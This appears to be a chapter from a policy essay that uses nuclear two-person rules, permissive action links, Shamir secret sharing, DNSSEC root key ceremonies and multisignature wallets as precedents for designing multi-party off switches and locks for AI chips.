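The most famous story about a second person refusing comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, American destroyers were dropping small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried one nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, very hot inside and low on battery power. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before firing. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer were in favour, but Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, refused.

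The evidence for this vote is thin and comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board. He recalled that Savitsky, believing that war might have begun, furiously ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. Savitsky then calmed down, Orlov said, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov did not describe a two-to-one vote. In 1997, Arkhipov said the danger came later, after the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft were flying low and firing past it. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine on the same mission, doubted that Savitsky came close to using the weapon.

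In *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005), the historian Svetlana Savranskaya collected the Soviet officers' accounts and found that they also remembered their instructions about the torpedoes differently. The captains formally needed an order from Moscow to fire, but as far as anyone has established, no lock controlled from Moscow would have stopped them from firing without that order.

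So B-59 is poor evidence that a three-key rule saved the world, but somewhat better evidence for having a second person who can argue. Arkhipov held the same rank as Savitsky and had a senior post in the brigade, so he could disagree with the captain more easily than a junior officer could. But he breathed the same bad air and was just as cut off from news, the kind of shared environment that had worried the Fletcher committee a year earlier. If Arkhipov had also concluded that war had begun, his agreement would have added very little.

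### The briefcases in August 1991

On August 18, 1991, officials plotting a coup confined the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday villa in Crimea and cut its telephone lines. David Hoffman describes the consequences for nuclear command in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The Soviet system had three briefcases for authorising a launch, which followed the president, Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov and Chief of the General Staff Mikhail Moiseyev. The briefcases only transmitted permission to the general staff, which would then have to send orders and codes to the forces before missiles could be fired.

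Gorbachev's briefcase was useless once the lines were cut, and the officers who looked after it went back to Moscow the next day. On paper, Gorbachev, Yazov and Moiseyev were the three people who held the means of authorising a launch. But for about three days Gorbachev was a prisoner of a coup that Yazov had helped to lead, and Moiseyev was Yazov's subordinate. It is still unclear whether Yazov and Moiseyev could have produced a valid order without Gorbachev.

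People with no formal vote may have restrained the plotters, if they needed restraining. The air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed the coup, and according to some later accounts he agreed with the heads of the navy and the rocket forces to ignore any launch order from the plotters. If so, they were exercising discretion that the American system denies its launch officers. A crew in a silo field would have seen a properly authenticated order and had no way to tell that the man entitled to give it was locked in a villa.

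### Subordinates and the person at the top

A good two-person rule makes it very hard for a subordinate acting alone to use a weapon without authority. The Air Force's rules don't place the same check on the person who gives that authority. They call for measures to prevent a deliberate launch "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". A president's choice to use nuclear weapons therefore remains arbitrary in Pettit's sense, even though hundreds of people handle the order under strict controls.

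The same could easily happen with an AI kill switch. Homeland Security could screen its staff, give two officers separate keys and have a second office confirm every shutdown order. A disgruntled employee would then find it very difficult to shut down a model. But a secretary who wanted to punish a company would only have to sign the order, and the two officers would check the signature and turn their keys. To restrain the secretary, at least one key would have to belong to someone the secretary can't command or replace.

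## Weapon locks and keys shared between allies

A president can neither command nor replace an allied government that holds a key. From 1958 the United States shared control of American nuclear weapons with several allies through *dual-key arrangements*, in which two states must both consent to a weapon's use. American inspectors later found that some allies could probably have used the weapons without American consent. The United States responded by building locks into the warheads. Sastry, Heim and colleagues cite those locks as a precedent for giving several parties control over AI training.

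### The Thor missiles in Britain

Between 1958 and 1963, the Royal Air Force operated sixty American-built Thor missiles that could reach the western Soviet Union from eastern England. Britain supplied the launch crews, while the United States kept ownership and custody of the warheads, as US law required. The two governments agreed to decide jointly on any launch.

Launching a Thor missile with an armed warhead took two keys. A British launch officer used one to start the countdown, and an American authentication officer used the other to arm the warhead. The British key alone could at most have launched the missile with an unarmed warhead, while the American key alone would have armed the warhead without launching the missile. This was a 2-of-2 threshold with a blocking group of one, meaning either officer could prevent an armed launch by withholding a key.

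Britain had a physical veto over the missile as well as an agreed one. British crews fuelled it, raised it and ran the countdown, so an American officer who wanted to fire it over their objections would have had to overpower them and carry out those steps himself. Britain had much less protection against American bombers flying from British bases. The two governments had an understanding that they would decide jointly on any use of the bases in an emergency, but American crews flew the aircraft and could arm the bombs without a British key. If a president had ignored the understanding, Britain could have complained or perhaps blocked the runway with lorries. Margaret Thatcher's government could have had a physical key to the American cruise missiles that arrived in the 1980s if it had bought them, but it chose to rely on the understanding.

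Even a physical veto applied only to particular weapons. Britain could keep the sixty Thor missiles it hosted on the ground by refusing to turn its key, but it couldn't stop the US president from launching other missiles from the United States or from submarines. Britain also couldn't launch the Thors without American agreement, though it had its own bombers and bombs that it could use independently.

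### The Jupiters in Italy and Turkey

The United States put similar missiles, called Jupiters, in Italy and Turkey. In April 1962 a group of American officials toured NATO bases to see how secure the warheads were. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a State Department observer's report on the tour, describes the Jupiter sites in detail.

The missiles stood upright in groups of three, with their warheads attached, and could be launched within fifteen minutes. An American officer sat in the launch van wearing three keys, one for each missile, which opened the locks on fuelling and final preparation. A separate firing key lay in a safe, and the person with the combination was to take the key out only on an authenticated order from NATO's European headquarters. Censors have blacked out who that person was, but it was presumably an officer of the host country.

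This resembles the Thor arrangement on paper, but the observer found that the American key was not much of an obstacle. Anyone who got the American officer out of the way could eventually reach the electrical circuit behind the lock and launch the missile. The Defense Department was considering replacing the key with a combination lock, which would only have made this take longer. Allied troops made up the whole guard force. At Air Force sites, the American "custodians" carried pistols for their own protection and had to rely on the allies to deal with intruders. Allied personnel also helped enforce the no-lone-zone rules on the Americans.

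An observer concluded that allied forces could "easily help themselves" to the weapons without American consent, and that the United States had no effective plan to stop them. American custody of the Jupiter warheads was "essentially symbolic". The Americans could not reach a warhead unless host personnel lowered the missile. About two years earlier, the United States had assured the Soviet Union that it had exclusive custody.

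Someone could crudely stop a Jupiter launch by shooting holes in the missile to let the fuel out, or by damaging the launch equipment with a grenade. Neither would keep the warhead out of the wrong hands. Removing all the warheads would have taken 45 hours, if enough cargo aircraft came. Equipment for lowering the Jupiters quickly, similar to what the Thors in Britain already had, was in production and could have cut this to about 24 hours with enough trained staff. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs tell the American commander in Turkey to destroy the Jupiters rather than allow a launch without his permission.

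Under the agreements, Italy and Turkey could block the use of the Jupiter missiles they hosted but could not use them alone. In practice, their troops might have been able to launch the missiles over American objections. The two governments still had no say over weapons elsewhere, and they couldn't count on keeping the ones they had. To help end the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy secretly promised Moscow that he would withdraw the Jupiters from Turkey, without telling the Turkish government.

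### Kennedy's order

Members of Congress saw the problem before the State Department's observer did. Late in 1960, a group from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for both houses, toured the European bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. According to a later account, they saw an allied aircraft on a runway, loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot decided to leave, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

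Representative Chet Holifield described the findings at a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), which he chaired. He said the United States had "token custody" of the weapons and had for practical purposes turned them over to its allies. He worried about unstable governments, communist infiltration and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". Agnew suggested an electronic lock with a master control in American hands. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, dates its first version to 1960. The device became known as a *permissive action link* (PAL), a lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it unusable until someone enters a code.

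On June 6, 1962, Kennedy ordered PALs for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. The order, National Security Action Memorandum 160, came with a memo from Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains both. Wiesner listed four things such a lock might be for:

1. stopping a single psychotic individual;
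2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
4. keeping a weapon unusable after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it.

He thought existing safeguards at least partly achieved the first. The fourth could not be achieved until designers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He expected the available equipment to deter the third kind of misuse and left the legal and political requirements to others. The narrowest of his five options locked only the Jupiters and the allied bombers on constant alert. Kennedy chose the broadest, which locked everything in the European theatre, including bombs for aircraft carriers in European waters.

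The armed forces worried that locked weapons wouldn't work when they needed them. General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to become NATO's commander in Europe, told the committee that a hurried device could leave American forces "disarmed, in effect". If an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the code, soldiers would be unable to use their weapons. The fear was reasonable, since Holifield's group had found one base that depended on local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris. Holifield wanted locks on weapons in allied hands but not on those aboard American ships. He also complained that some of the president's advisers cared too much about treating every ally alike.

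In the talk *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher who has pieced together the public record, reports that the generals eventually accepted the locks. Locks let them put short-range nuclear weapons near the front line in Germany, where Soviet troops might overrun them, without giving the Soviets usable bombs. Fitting the locks still took a long time. In 1974, when two NATO members quarrelled (probably Greece and Turkey), the American defence secretary learned that many of the weapons in the area had no locks.

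### What the lock does

Most details of PALs remain secret, but the principle is simple. A nuclear weapon needs electrical power to charge the unit that fires its detonators. A 1961 design memo proposed putting a coded switch inside the weapon, in the circuits that arm it, with a cable to a socket on the outside. The switch would keep the circuits open, so the weapon could not arm, until someone entered the right code through the socket. Simpler weapons got a mechanical combination lock over the hole for a plug needed to arm them.

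A thief can try to guess the code or bypass the lock. The early electronic models took a four-digit code, with only 10,000 possibilities. Later ones take six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Bypassing was harder to prevent. Sandia's first device, in 1962, would have delayed someone who could take a warhead apart by only two to four hours, which would help mainly if friendly soldiers were on their way. Designers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, worked on a lock that would make the weapon unusable if anyone tampered with it. In later models, an attempt to bypass the lock leaves the weapon unusable until a factory rebuilds it. Analysts writing in the 1980s believed that even a national laboratory with a full set of drawings could not detonate one of these weapons without the code.

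PALs addressed the weakness at the Jupiter sites because an ally who pushed the American officer aside would still lack the code. Before, the host's soldiers might have been able to use the weapon alone. With PALs, they could not use it without Washington, and the host's crews were still needed for at least the weapons on its own aircraft and missiles. The locks made the dual-key arrangement work more like the agreements described, but only by strengthening the American veto, since the host's veto still came from having its crews at the controls.

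### The eight zeros

A coded lock can restrain people only if they don't know the code. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer and later a scholar at Princeton, claimed that for years the code that unlocked American missiles was 00000000, and that all the crews knew it. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally made sure the missiles had proper locks. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes Blair's account, in which McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him about the zeros.

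The Air Force denies that anyone ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. The military gave this answer after the House Armed Services Committee asked about the claim, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

In a published reply, Blair (2015) quotes the 1973 edition of the Air Force's manual, which describes a panel in the launch centre with eight dials, normally set to 00000000. To unlock the missiles, an officer turned a switch beside the dials, and the launch checklist had no step for entering a code first. This is strong evidence that the dials stood at zero. But according to the manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the launch equipment, so the Air Force may mean that the zeros were not themselves the code.

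Where the code was kept matters more than what its digits were, which the two sides could argue about forever. Blair has even better evidence on the code's location, from the 1977 official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. The command wanted to let one officer sleep on duty. To do that safely, it had to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. From then on, the code arrived with the launch order. Until 1977, then, the code was in the same room as the crew. Crews still needed each other's launch votes, but no lock stopped enough of them from launching together without an order from above.

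The Minuteman code was not strictly a permissive action link (PAL), because a PAL sits inside the warhead and the code controlled the missile that carried it (Bellovin, *The secret code is 00000000*, 2004). The Pentagon had considered PALs for Minuteman but put off the decision until it had a feasibility report (U.S. Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Bellovin isn't surprised that the code was all zeros, because the people who ordered PALs were worried about allies and invading armies, and the Pentagon was very worried about locks that failed shut.

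The story is still a warning for anyone designing an off switch. McNamara was at the top of the chain of command, yet he apparently misunderstood his own locks for decades. A foreign government relying on another country's lock would be even less likely to discover that the code was not secret.

### The Multilateral Force

Dual keys gave each ally a veto over the weapons on its own territory. In the early 1960s, American officials proposed a more ambitious arrangement, the Multilateral Force, in which NATO members would jointly own a fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris nuclear missiles, with sailors from several countries on each ship. Its supporters hoped to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence so that it would not want a bomb of its own.

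Sailors from several NATO countries served together on an American destroyer for well over a year to test the idea, and mixed crews turned out to be workable. The harder question was who would have to agree before the ships fired. In a simplified fleet with five members, the main options look like this:

| Rule for firing | Who can block |
|---|---|
| All five members agree | Any one member |
| Any three members agree | Any three members |
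| Three members agree, including the United States | The United States alone, or any three of the others |

Under the first rule, the fleet could not drag any member into a nuclear war. But the Soviet Union would only have to frighten one member, so the fleet might not deter anybody. Under the second, three European governments could fire American-made warheads against the wishes of the United States, which both Congress and Moscow would have disliked. The third would protect the United States, but the Europeans would be paying for a force they could not use without American permission, though they already had American protection without buying any ships.

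American officials insisted on a veto and hinted that they might reconsider if Europe ever united politically. This position did not satisfy governments that wanted a real say, and it alarmed those that feared West Germany would get one. Bellovin writes that the Soviets, less than twenty years after the war, found the prospect of German access to nuclear weapons extremely threatening. France would not join, Britain was unenthusiastic and proposed a different plan, and President Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964.

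The plan failed partly because of its voting rule, and no choice of threshold could have solved the problem. The United States wanted the Europeans to feel that they shared control, but it also wanted to be certain that the missiles would never fire without its consent. If it kept a veto and thousands of other weapons, a vote in the joint fleet gave the Europeans little control. A shared AI off switch could have the same problem if one member owned most of the world's chips and the switch covered only a few of them.

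### NATO's bombs today

NATO kept a more modest form of nuclear sharing. Independent estimates put about a hundred American B61 bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American personnel guard the bombs in underground vaults, and most of the host countries train pilots to drop them. Britain said in 2025 that it would buy aircraft for the same mission.

Under NATO's stated procedure, a nuclear mission needs approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. Of these, only the president's consent is tied to the codes for the bombs. The other two are agreed restraints, like Britain's understanding about the bombers. An ally whose pilots are to carry out the mission can also physically stop it by keeping its aircraft on the ground. Italy's physical veto is weaker at Aviano, where American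 aircraft can carry the bombs.

Holifield's "Colonel's Revolt" no longer seems far-fetched. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkish authorities arrested the Turkish commander of Incirlik, the base where the American bombs are thought to be. With PALs in the bombs and the vaults closed, he would have had great difficulty using one, whereas the Jupiter missiles of 1962 would have been a much easier target.

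### How far the lock is a precedent for AI

Permissive action links (PALs) are a good precedent for separating possession of a device from permission to use it. A warhead in Turkey and an AI chip in a foreign data centre pose a similar problem, because the people holding the device are not the people who are supposed to decide when it may run. A lock that is closed by default deals with this, since nobody has to reach the device in time to switch it off.

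These locks are a poor precedent for control by several parties. Anyone who has the code can open the lock, and the United States issued the codes and decided who would hold them. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the code, and that headquarters could give it to the American custodian beside the weapon if circumstances demanded it. That would have put control back where it was before the lock, without any ally's agreement. On AI chips, a lock like this would give one government the halting power that a multi-key arrangement is supposed to divide.

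A state can also divide control without a lock. The United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. According to Bellovin, the Soviets turned it down because they preferred to have people watch each other, with the military, the KGB and a political officer each having a part. But all three answered to the same leadership in Moscow.

Chips would be harder to lock than bombs in some ways. A thief with a stolen warhead has to beat the lock before soldiers arrive, but a company with a warehouse of chips can spend years trying to break the locks and ruin a few hundred chips in the process. A weapon needs permission once, whereas an AI system may run for months, so its chips would need either a way to lock again or a permission that expires. The United States could keep the workings of PALs secret because its allies did not depend on them for protection, but China and the United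 States would each be unlikely to accept a secret lock from the other on their data centres.

Some PALs let two people split the code itself. Later versions of the mechanical lock took four digits so that each person could know half, which the military calls split knowledge. An honest pair would need each other to open the lock, but someone who knows two of the digits has only 100 combinations left to try, compared with 10,000 for someone who knows none. On a mechanical lock with no limit on attempts, one determined officer could try all 100 in an afternoon. A safe way of dividing the code would have to leave a person with one piece no better able to guess it than a person with none.

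## Secret sharing and the keys to the Internet's naming system

In 1979, Adi Shamir found a way to divide a secret using school geometry. Two points determine a straight line, but any number of lines pass through a single point. Three points determine a parabola, and four determine a cubic curve. To divide a secret so that any three people can recover it, Shamir hides it in a parabola and gives each person one point on the curve.

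### Five shares of the number 42

Suppose the secret is 42 and any three of five people should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme, called the dealer, picks two more numbers at random, say 7 and 3, and writes down the formula for a curve, f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x². At x = 0 the last two terms vanish, so the curve's height there is the secret. The dealer calculates the height at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, gives each person one result and destroys the formula.

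The dealer does all this modulo 97, which means subtracting 97 from any result of 97 or more, much as people subtract 12 from the hours on a clock.

| Holder (x) | 42 + 7x + 3x² | Share, modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 68 | 68 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 118 | 21 |
| 5 | 152 | 55 |

Now holders 1, 3 and 5 meet. They know that the curve has the form a + bx + cx² and that a is the secret. Their shares give them three equations:

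- a + b + c = 52
- a + 3b + 9c = 90
- a + 5b + 25c = 55

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2b + 8c = 38, or b + 4c = 19. Subtracting the second from the third gives 2b + 16c = −35. Adding 97 turns −35 into 62, so b + 8c = 31. Subtracting b + 4c = 19 from this gives 4c = 12, so c = 3 and b = 7. The secret is therefore 52 − 7 − 3 = 42, and any other three holders would get the same answer.

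If holder 5 does not take part, the other two have only the first two equations. These give b = 19 − 4c and a = 33 + 3c, but c could be any number from 0 to 96. If c is 3, the secret is 42. If c is 4, it is 45, and if c is 68, it is 43. As c runs through its 97 possible values, a takes every value from 0 to 96 exactly once. The dealer chose c at random, so all 97 secrets remain equally likely, and the two holders know no more about the secret than a stranger does.

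The scheme needs modular arithmetic to stop two holders from narrowing down the secret. If a, b and c were ordinary non-negative whole numbers, c could be at most 4, because a larger c would make b negative. Two holders would then have only five secrets to try: 33, 36, 39, 42 and 45.

A real key has to be far larger than 97, or a thief could try every possibility. Shamir requires a prime number bigger than both the secret and the number of shares. The dealer can create a share for a sixth person (it would be 95) without changing the other five. The dealer can also issue a fresh set by drawing a new curve through the same secret, which stops a thief from combining two old shares with a new one. But three former holders who kept their old shares could still recover the secret, and nobody can check that they threw the shares away.

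George Blakley independently published a different scheme the same year. In it, the secret is a point in space and each share is a plane through that point, so three suitably chosen planes meet only at the secret. Shamir called Blakley's method somewhat less efficient than his own, which became the standard.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

Secret sharing protects a key only while it is in pieces. In Shamir's example of a company, a machine reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the signature key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir points out that the machine holds no secrets between cheques, so nobody needs to guard it against inspection. It still has to be guarded against tampering, because an engineer who altered it to keep a copy of the key could sign alone from then on, and the executives might never find out. The dealer who splits the key is a similar weak point,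 because they know the whole secret at the start.

A dishonest holder can also spoil the result. If holder 5 hands in 56 instead of 55, the equations give 6 instead of 42, and the arithmetic doesn't show who lied. Holder 5, who knows the true share, can still work out the real secret, while the other two are left with the wrong one. Later schemes let holders check one another's shares.

*Threshold signatures* let holders sign without rebuilding the key. Each holder uses a share to produce part of a signature, and anybody can combine enough parts into a complete one. This works because the secret is a weighted sum of the shares. For holders 1, 3 and 5, it is 14 × 52 + 23 × 90 + 61 × 55, modulo 97. The weights (14, 23 and 61) depend only on which holders take part.

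As a toy example, let the signature on a message be the message multiplied by the key. If the message is 10 and the key is 42, the signature is 420, which is 32 modulo 97. The three holders can compute this signature without reconstructing the key. Each multiplies 10 by their own weight and share, which gives 5, 39 and 85, and these add up to 129, or 32 modulo 97. This toy scheme would be useless in practice, because anyone who knew the message could divide the signature by 10 to find the key. Real schemes replace the multiplication with an operation that nobody can feasibly undo. The holders can also create their shares jointly, so that no dealer ever knows the key, although protocols for doing this are easy to get wrong.

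Cryptographers are still making these schemes more practical. In an abstract posted by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), Scott Griffy and colleagues describe a specialised threshold signature with several signers, "none of whom knows the signing key". An earlier version required the signers to exchange messages while signing, which the abstract calls far from practical. In the new version, each signer computes a contribution alone.

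Multisignature schemes, which guard many cryptocurrency wallets, never rebuild a key either, since each holder has a separate one. The main difference is that an AI chip that accepted threshold signatures would store one public key for the whole group instead of a list of the holders' public keys. The group could then replace a member by issuing new shares, without changing any chip, as long as too few people kept their old shares to produce a signature. But an outsider usually can't tell from a threshold signature who took part. If two of three governments used one to halt everyone's AI systems, the users might never learn which two.

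### Who holds the keys to the root

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, the file at the top of this system, lists where to find the servers for .com, .uk and every other top-level domain. Since 2010 a signature on this file has let resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, check that nobody has forged it. The root key-signing key signs a second key, which signs the zone, as BTW Media's *Gaurab Raj Upadhaya and the bounded custody of the root key* explains.

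In 2008 the website of the US government's telecommunications agency carried a plan, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, under which two or more organisations would each have held a fragment of the root key. Today's arrangement is more centralised. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit in California, and its affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, run the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which looks after the root. They control the buildings and equipment, and invite outsiders to hold some of the things needed to use the key.

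These outsiders, the trusted community representatives, come from the technical community around the DNS. There are 21 of them, according to ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop* (2021). Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven for a facility in El Segundo, California, and seven for its replica in Culpeper, Virginia. The other seven are recovery key share holders. Upadhaya, from Nepal, was an officer for Culpeper from 2010 to 2023, and Bevil Wooding of Trinidad and Tobago has held a recovery share since 2010. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* also lists twelve backups, from countries including Morocco, Canada and the Netherlands.

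| Role | What each person holds | Consents needed | Blocking group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic officer | A key to a safe deposit box inside the facility | 3 of the facility's 7 | 5 |
| Recovery key share holder | A share of a key that protects the backups | 5 of 7 | 3 |

Each threshold suits its job. Signing is routine, and late signatures would eventually cause trouble for users, so it should be easy to gather enough officers. IANA invites more than three to each ceremony in case flights are delayed, according to its *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. Recovery should almost never happen, and a group that could do it secretly might build a second copy of the root key elsewhere, so the threshold should be high.

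Only the recovery arrangement is secret sharing in Shamir's sense. In normal operation, the whole root key is stored in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs with the key without letting anyone read it. The officers' credentials unlock the module, so their 3-of-7 threshold holds only if the device works as intended. The recovery threshold is enforced mathematically, so a thief with four shares could not work out the secret, just as the two holders in the example above could not.

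### What happens at a ceremony

The representatives and IANA's staff meet about four times a year for a key signing ceremony that lasts three or four hours. The ceremonies usually alternate between the two sites.

1. Staff open two safes. One contains the hardware modules, and the other contains the safe deposit boxes.
2. At least three officers unlock their boxes and take out the credentials.
3. The officers and staff use the credentials to activate a module.
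4. The module signs the zone-signing keys for a coming quarter. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* listed the signing of the keys for the last quarter of 2026 as the main task for Ceremony 62, on August 12. Staff were also due to destroy two old modules.
5. Everyone watches as staff seal the equipment and credentials and return them to the safes.

Schneier (2020) notes in *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* that those present check each step and that anyone can watch a livestream. IANA publishes the scripts, logs and photographs, and hires independent auditors. The officers have to attest to the wider Internet community that the ceremony went properly. They are more useful as witnesses than a second launch officer would be, because they work for other organisations and can complain in public.

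### What the representatives cannot control

The officers have no say over what the root zone contains, although journalists often describe them as holding the keys to the Internet. Under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), Public Technical Identifiers receives and checks requests from the operators of top-level domains, and a separate company, the Root Zone Maintainer, makes the changes. Three officers who wanted to remove France's .fr domain could not do it at a ceremony.

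They also can't make anyone trust a new key. Each resolver that checks signatures has its own copy of the public key, or a fingerprint of it, called a trust anchor. The IETF's *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2025) explains that people decide to trust such a key outside the system that relies on it. This became a practical problem in 2017, when ICANN planned to replace the root key for the first time. CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) recounts that resolvers had an automatic way to adopt the new key, but nobody had tested it on a real change of the root key. New data suggested that many resolvers might not be ready, so ICANN postponed the change for a year and completed it in October 2018 with few problems. BTW Media's *ICANN made the DNSSEC root key rollover a public test* describes ICANN and its affiliate as controlling both the ceremonies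 and the final decision to proceed.

The officers could in theory cause a halt by lapse by refusing to turn up. Signatures on the root expire, and if nobody replaced them, resolvers that check signatures would start rejecting the root's data, and names would stop working for their users. Each facility needs three officers, so five at each site, or ten of the fourteen, would have to refuse. ICANN would probably have weeks or months to respond before anything stopped. It chooses the officers, so it could appoint more cooperative ones, and it could also have a locksmith open the safes, which it holds.

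### The jammed safe

ICANN needed the locksmith on 11 February 2020, the day before Ceremony 40 in El Segundo. Staff doing routine maintenance found that part of a lock would not retract and one of the two safes would not open. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, announced a postponement and said IANA might move the ceremony to Virginia. Some participants had already flown to California.

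The next day Kim Davies, who runs IANA, briefed the trusted community representatives on the fault and his staff's proposed repair. Work began on Friday the 14th, and a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). By Saturday the safe was open. In *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, Davies (2020) scheduled the ceremony for that afternoon, California time, and it took place three days late.

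The 3-of-7 rule allows for four missing officers at a site, but it did not help here because all seven depended on the same safe. The second facility and IANA's practice of signing well ahead protected ICANN instead, so a delay of a few days used up some of the spare time but caused no interruption.

In April the officers themselves could not travel because of the pandemic. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that ICANN moved Ceremony 41 from Virginia to California and limited attendance to the minimum number of staff. Four representatives had sent in their safe deposit keys, and employees stood in for them. With the approval of ICANN's board, the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, because nobody knew when the next normal ceremony could happen.

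This was a sensible emergency measure, and the four consented by handing over their keys. But once one organisation's employees held all four keys, they no longer provided four independent checks. An officer watching from home could object but could no longer withhold the key. Signing for nine months also weakened any later refusal, as a longer licence on an AI chip would.

### The cryptographers' lost key

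A lost key caused more trouble in 2025 for the IACR, whose members include many of the world's leading cryptographers. It was electing three directors and four officers with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key material, and decrypting the result required all three parts. After about a month of voting, two trustees supplied theirs, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key.

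The IACR's 3-of-3 rule prevented any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes, but it also meant that any one trustee could block decryption, even by accident. The IACR had no backup and no replica like ICANN's in Virginia. ICANN can have a locksmith drill through a safe in an emergency, but nobody can break encryption that works properly. Having no emergency way in is partly an advantage, because an organisation could also use one when there is no emergency. ICANN asks people to trust it not to do so, while the IACR had no way in and had to throw away its election.

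The association reran the vote from November 21 to December 20 with the same candidates and electoral roll. Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, reports that the association adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, the outgoing president, took his place. The rerun evidently worked, since IACR now lists Allison Bishop as president for 2026 to 2028.

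heise online's *WTF* describes the new rule as a slight weakening of the association's security. Whether it is slight depends on which failure one fears. Suppose each trustee has a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a key, independently of the others. Under 3-of-3, an election fails about three times in a hundred, and under 2-of-3 about three times in ten thousand. But if each trustee also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being willing to cheat, the chance that enough of them would collude rises from one in a million to about three in ten thousand. These odds are invented, and trustees who know each other well may not be independent.

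The old rule was therefore less foolish than it looked afterwards. Repeating an election takes a month and causes some embarrassment, but an association can't make votes secret again once two trustees have read them. A 3-of-5 rule would still have required three people to collude, while allowing two to lose their keys. On the same odds, the chance of losing the results and the chance of successful collusion would each be about one in a hundred thousand, though the IACR would have had to find two more trustees.

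## Multisignature wallets and how their divided control failed

Nobody knows the odds that a trustee will lose a key or cheat, but cryptocurrency companies have used divided control against real thieves, some of them working for North Korea. Many of these companies keep their money in multisignature wallets, which release funds only when enough key-holders sign. In several of the largest thefts, the wallet received all the valid signatures it needed and sent the money to the thieves.

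### How the wallet counts signatures

A multisignature wallet is an account that requires signatures from several people to make a payment. It is held on a blockchain, a payment record that many computers maintain together. If a company's five directors use a 3-of-5 rule, they can pay a supplier 10 bitcoin once three of them have signed the payment. The computers check each signature against the wallet's list of public keys. Each signature covers that exact payment, so if someone changes the amount or the recipient after signing, the signatures no longer match and the payment fails.

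Each director has a separate key rather than a share of one key, so the signatures normally show which keys were used to approve a payment. After thieves robbed the Ronin network in 2022, its operators matched the signatures on the false withdrawals to five key-holders. If an AI off switch worked the same way, users of a halted system could find out whose keys were used to halt it, though the signatures wouldn't show whether the rightful holders had used them.

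The rule is also code, and someone may be able to change it. On the Ethereum blockchain, a wallet is often a small program that holds the money and points to a second program containing the rules. The owners can fix a bug or add a feature by pointing the wallet to a new set of rules. But if someone tricks them into signing such a change, the new rules may no longer require their signatures.

A wallet can also have a second way to release its funds, and anyone assessing the wallet has to count both. Liquid, a payment network built on Bitcoin, normally needs 11 of 15 signers to release its bitcoin. Protos' *How 4,000 BTC walked out of Blockstream’s Liquid Network* describes an emergency route that needs just two of three backup keys after a wait of about 56 days. This route presumably exists in case too many of the fifteen signers lose their keys.

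### Nine keys and one company

Ronin serves the online game Axie Infinity, and its bridge held players' money while they used equivalent tokens in the game. Under the bridge's 5-of-9 rule, a withdrawal needed keys from five of nine validators, the computers that confirm transactions. On March 23, 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-linked tokens, worth about $622 million according to Fortune (2022).

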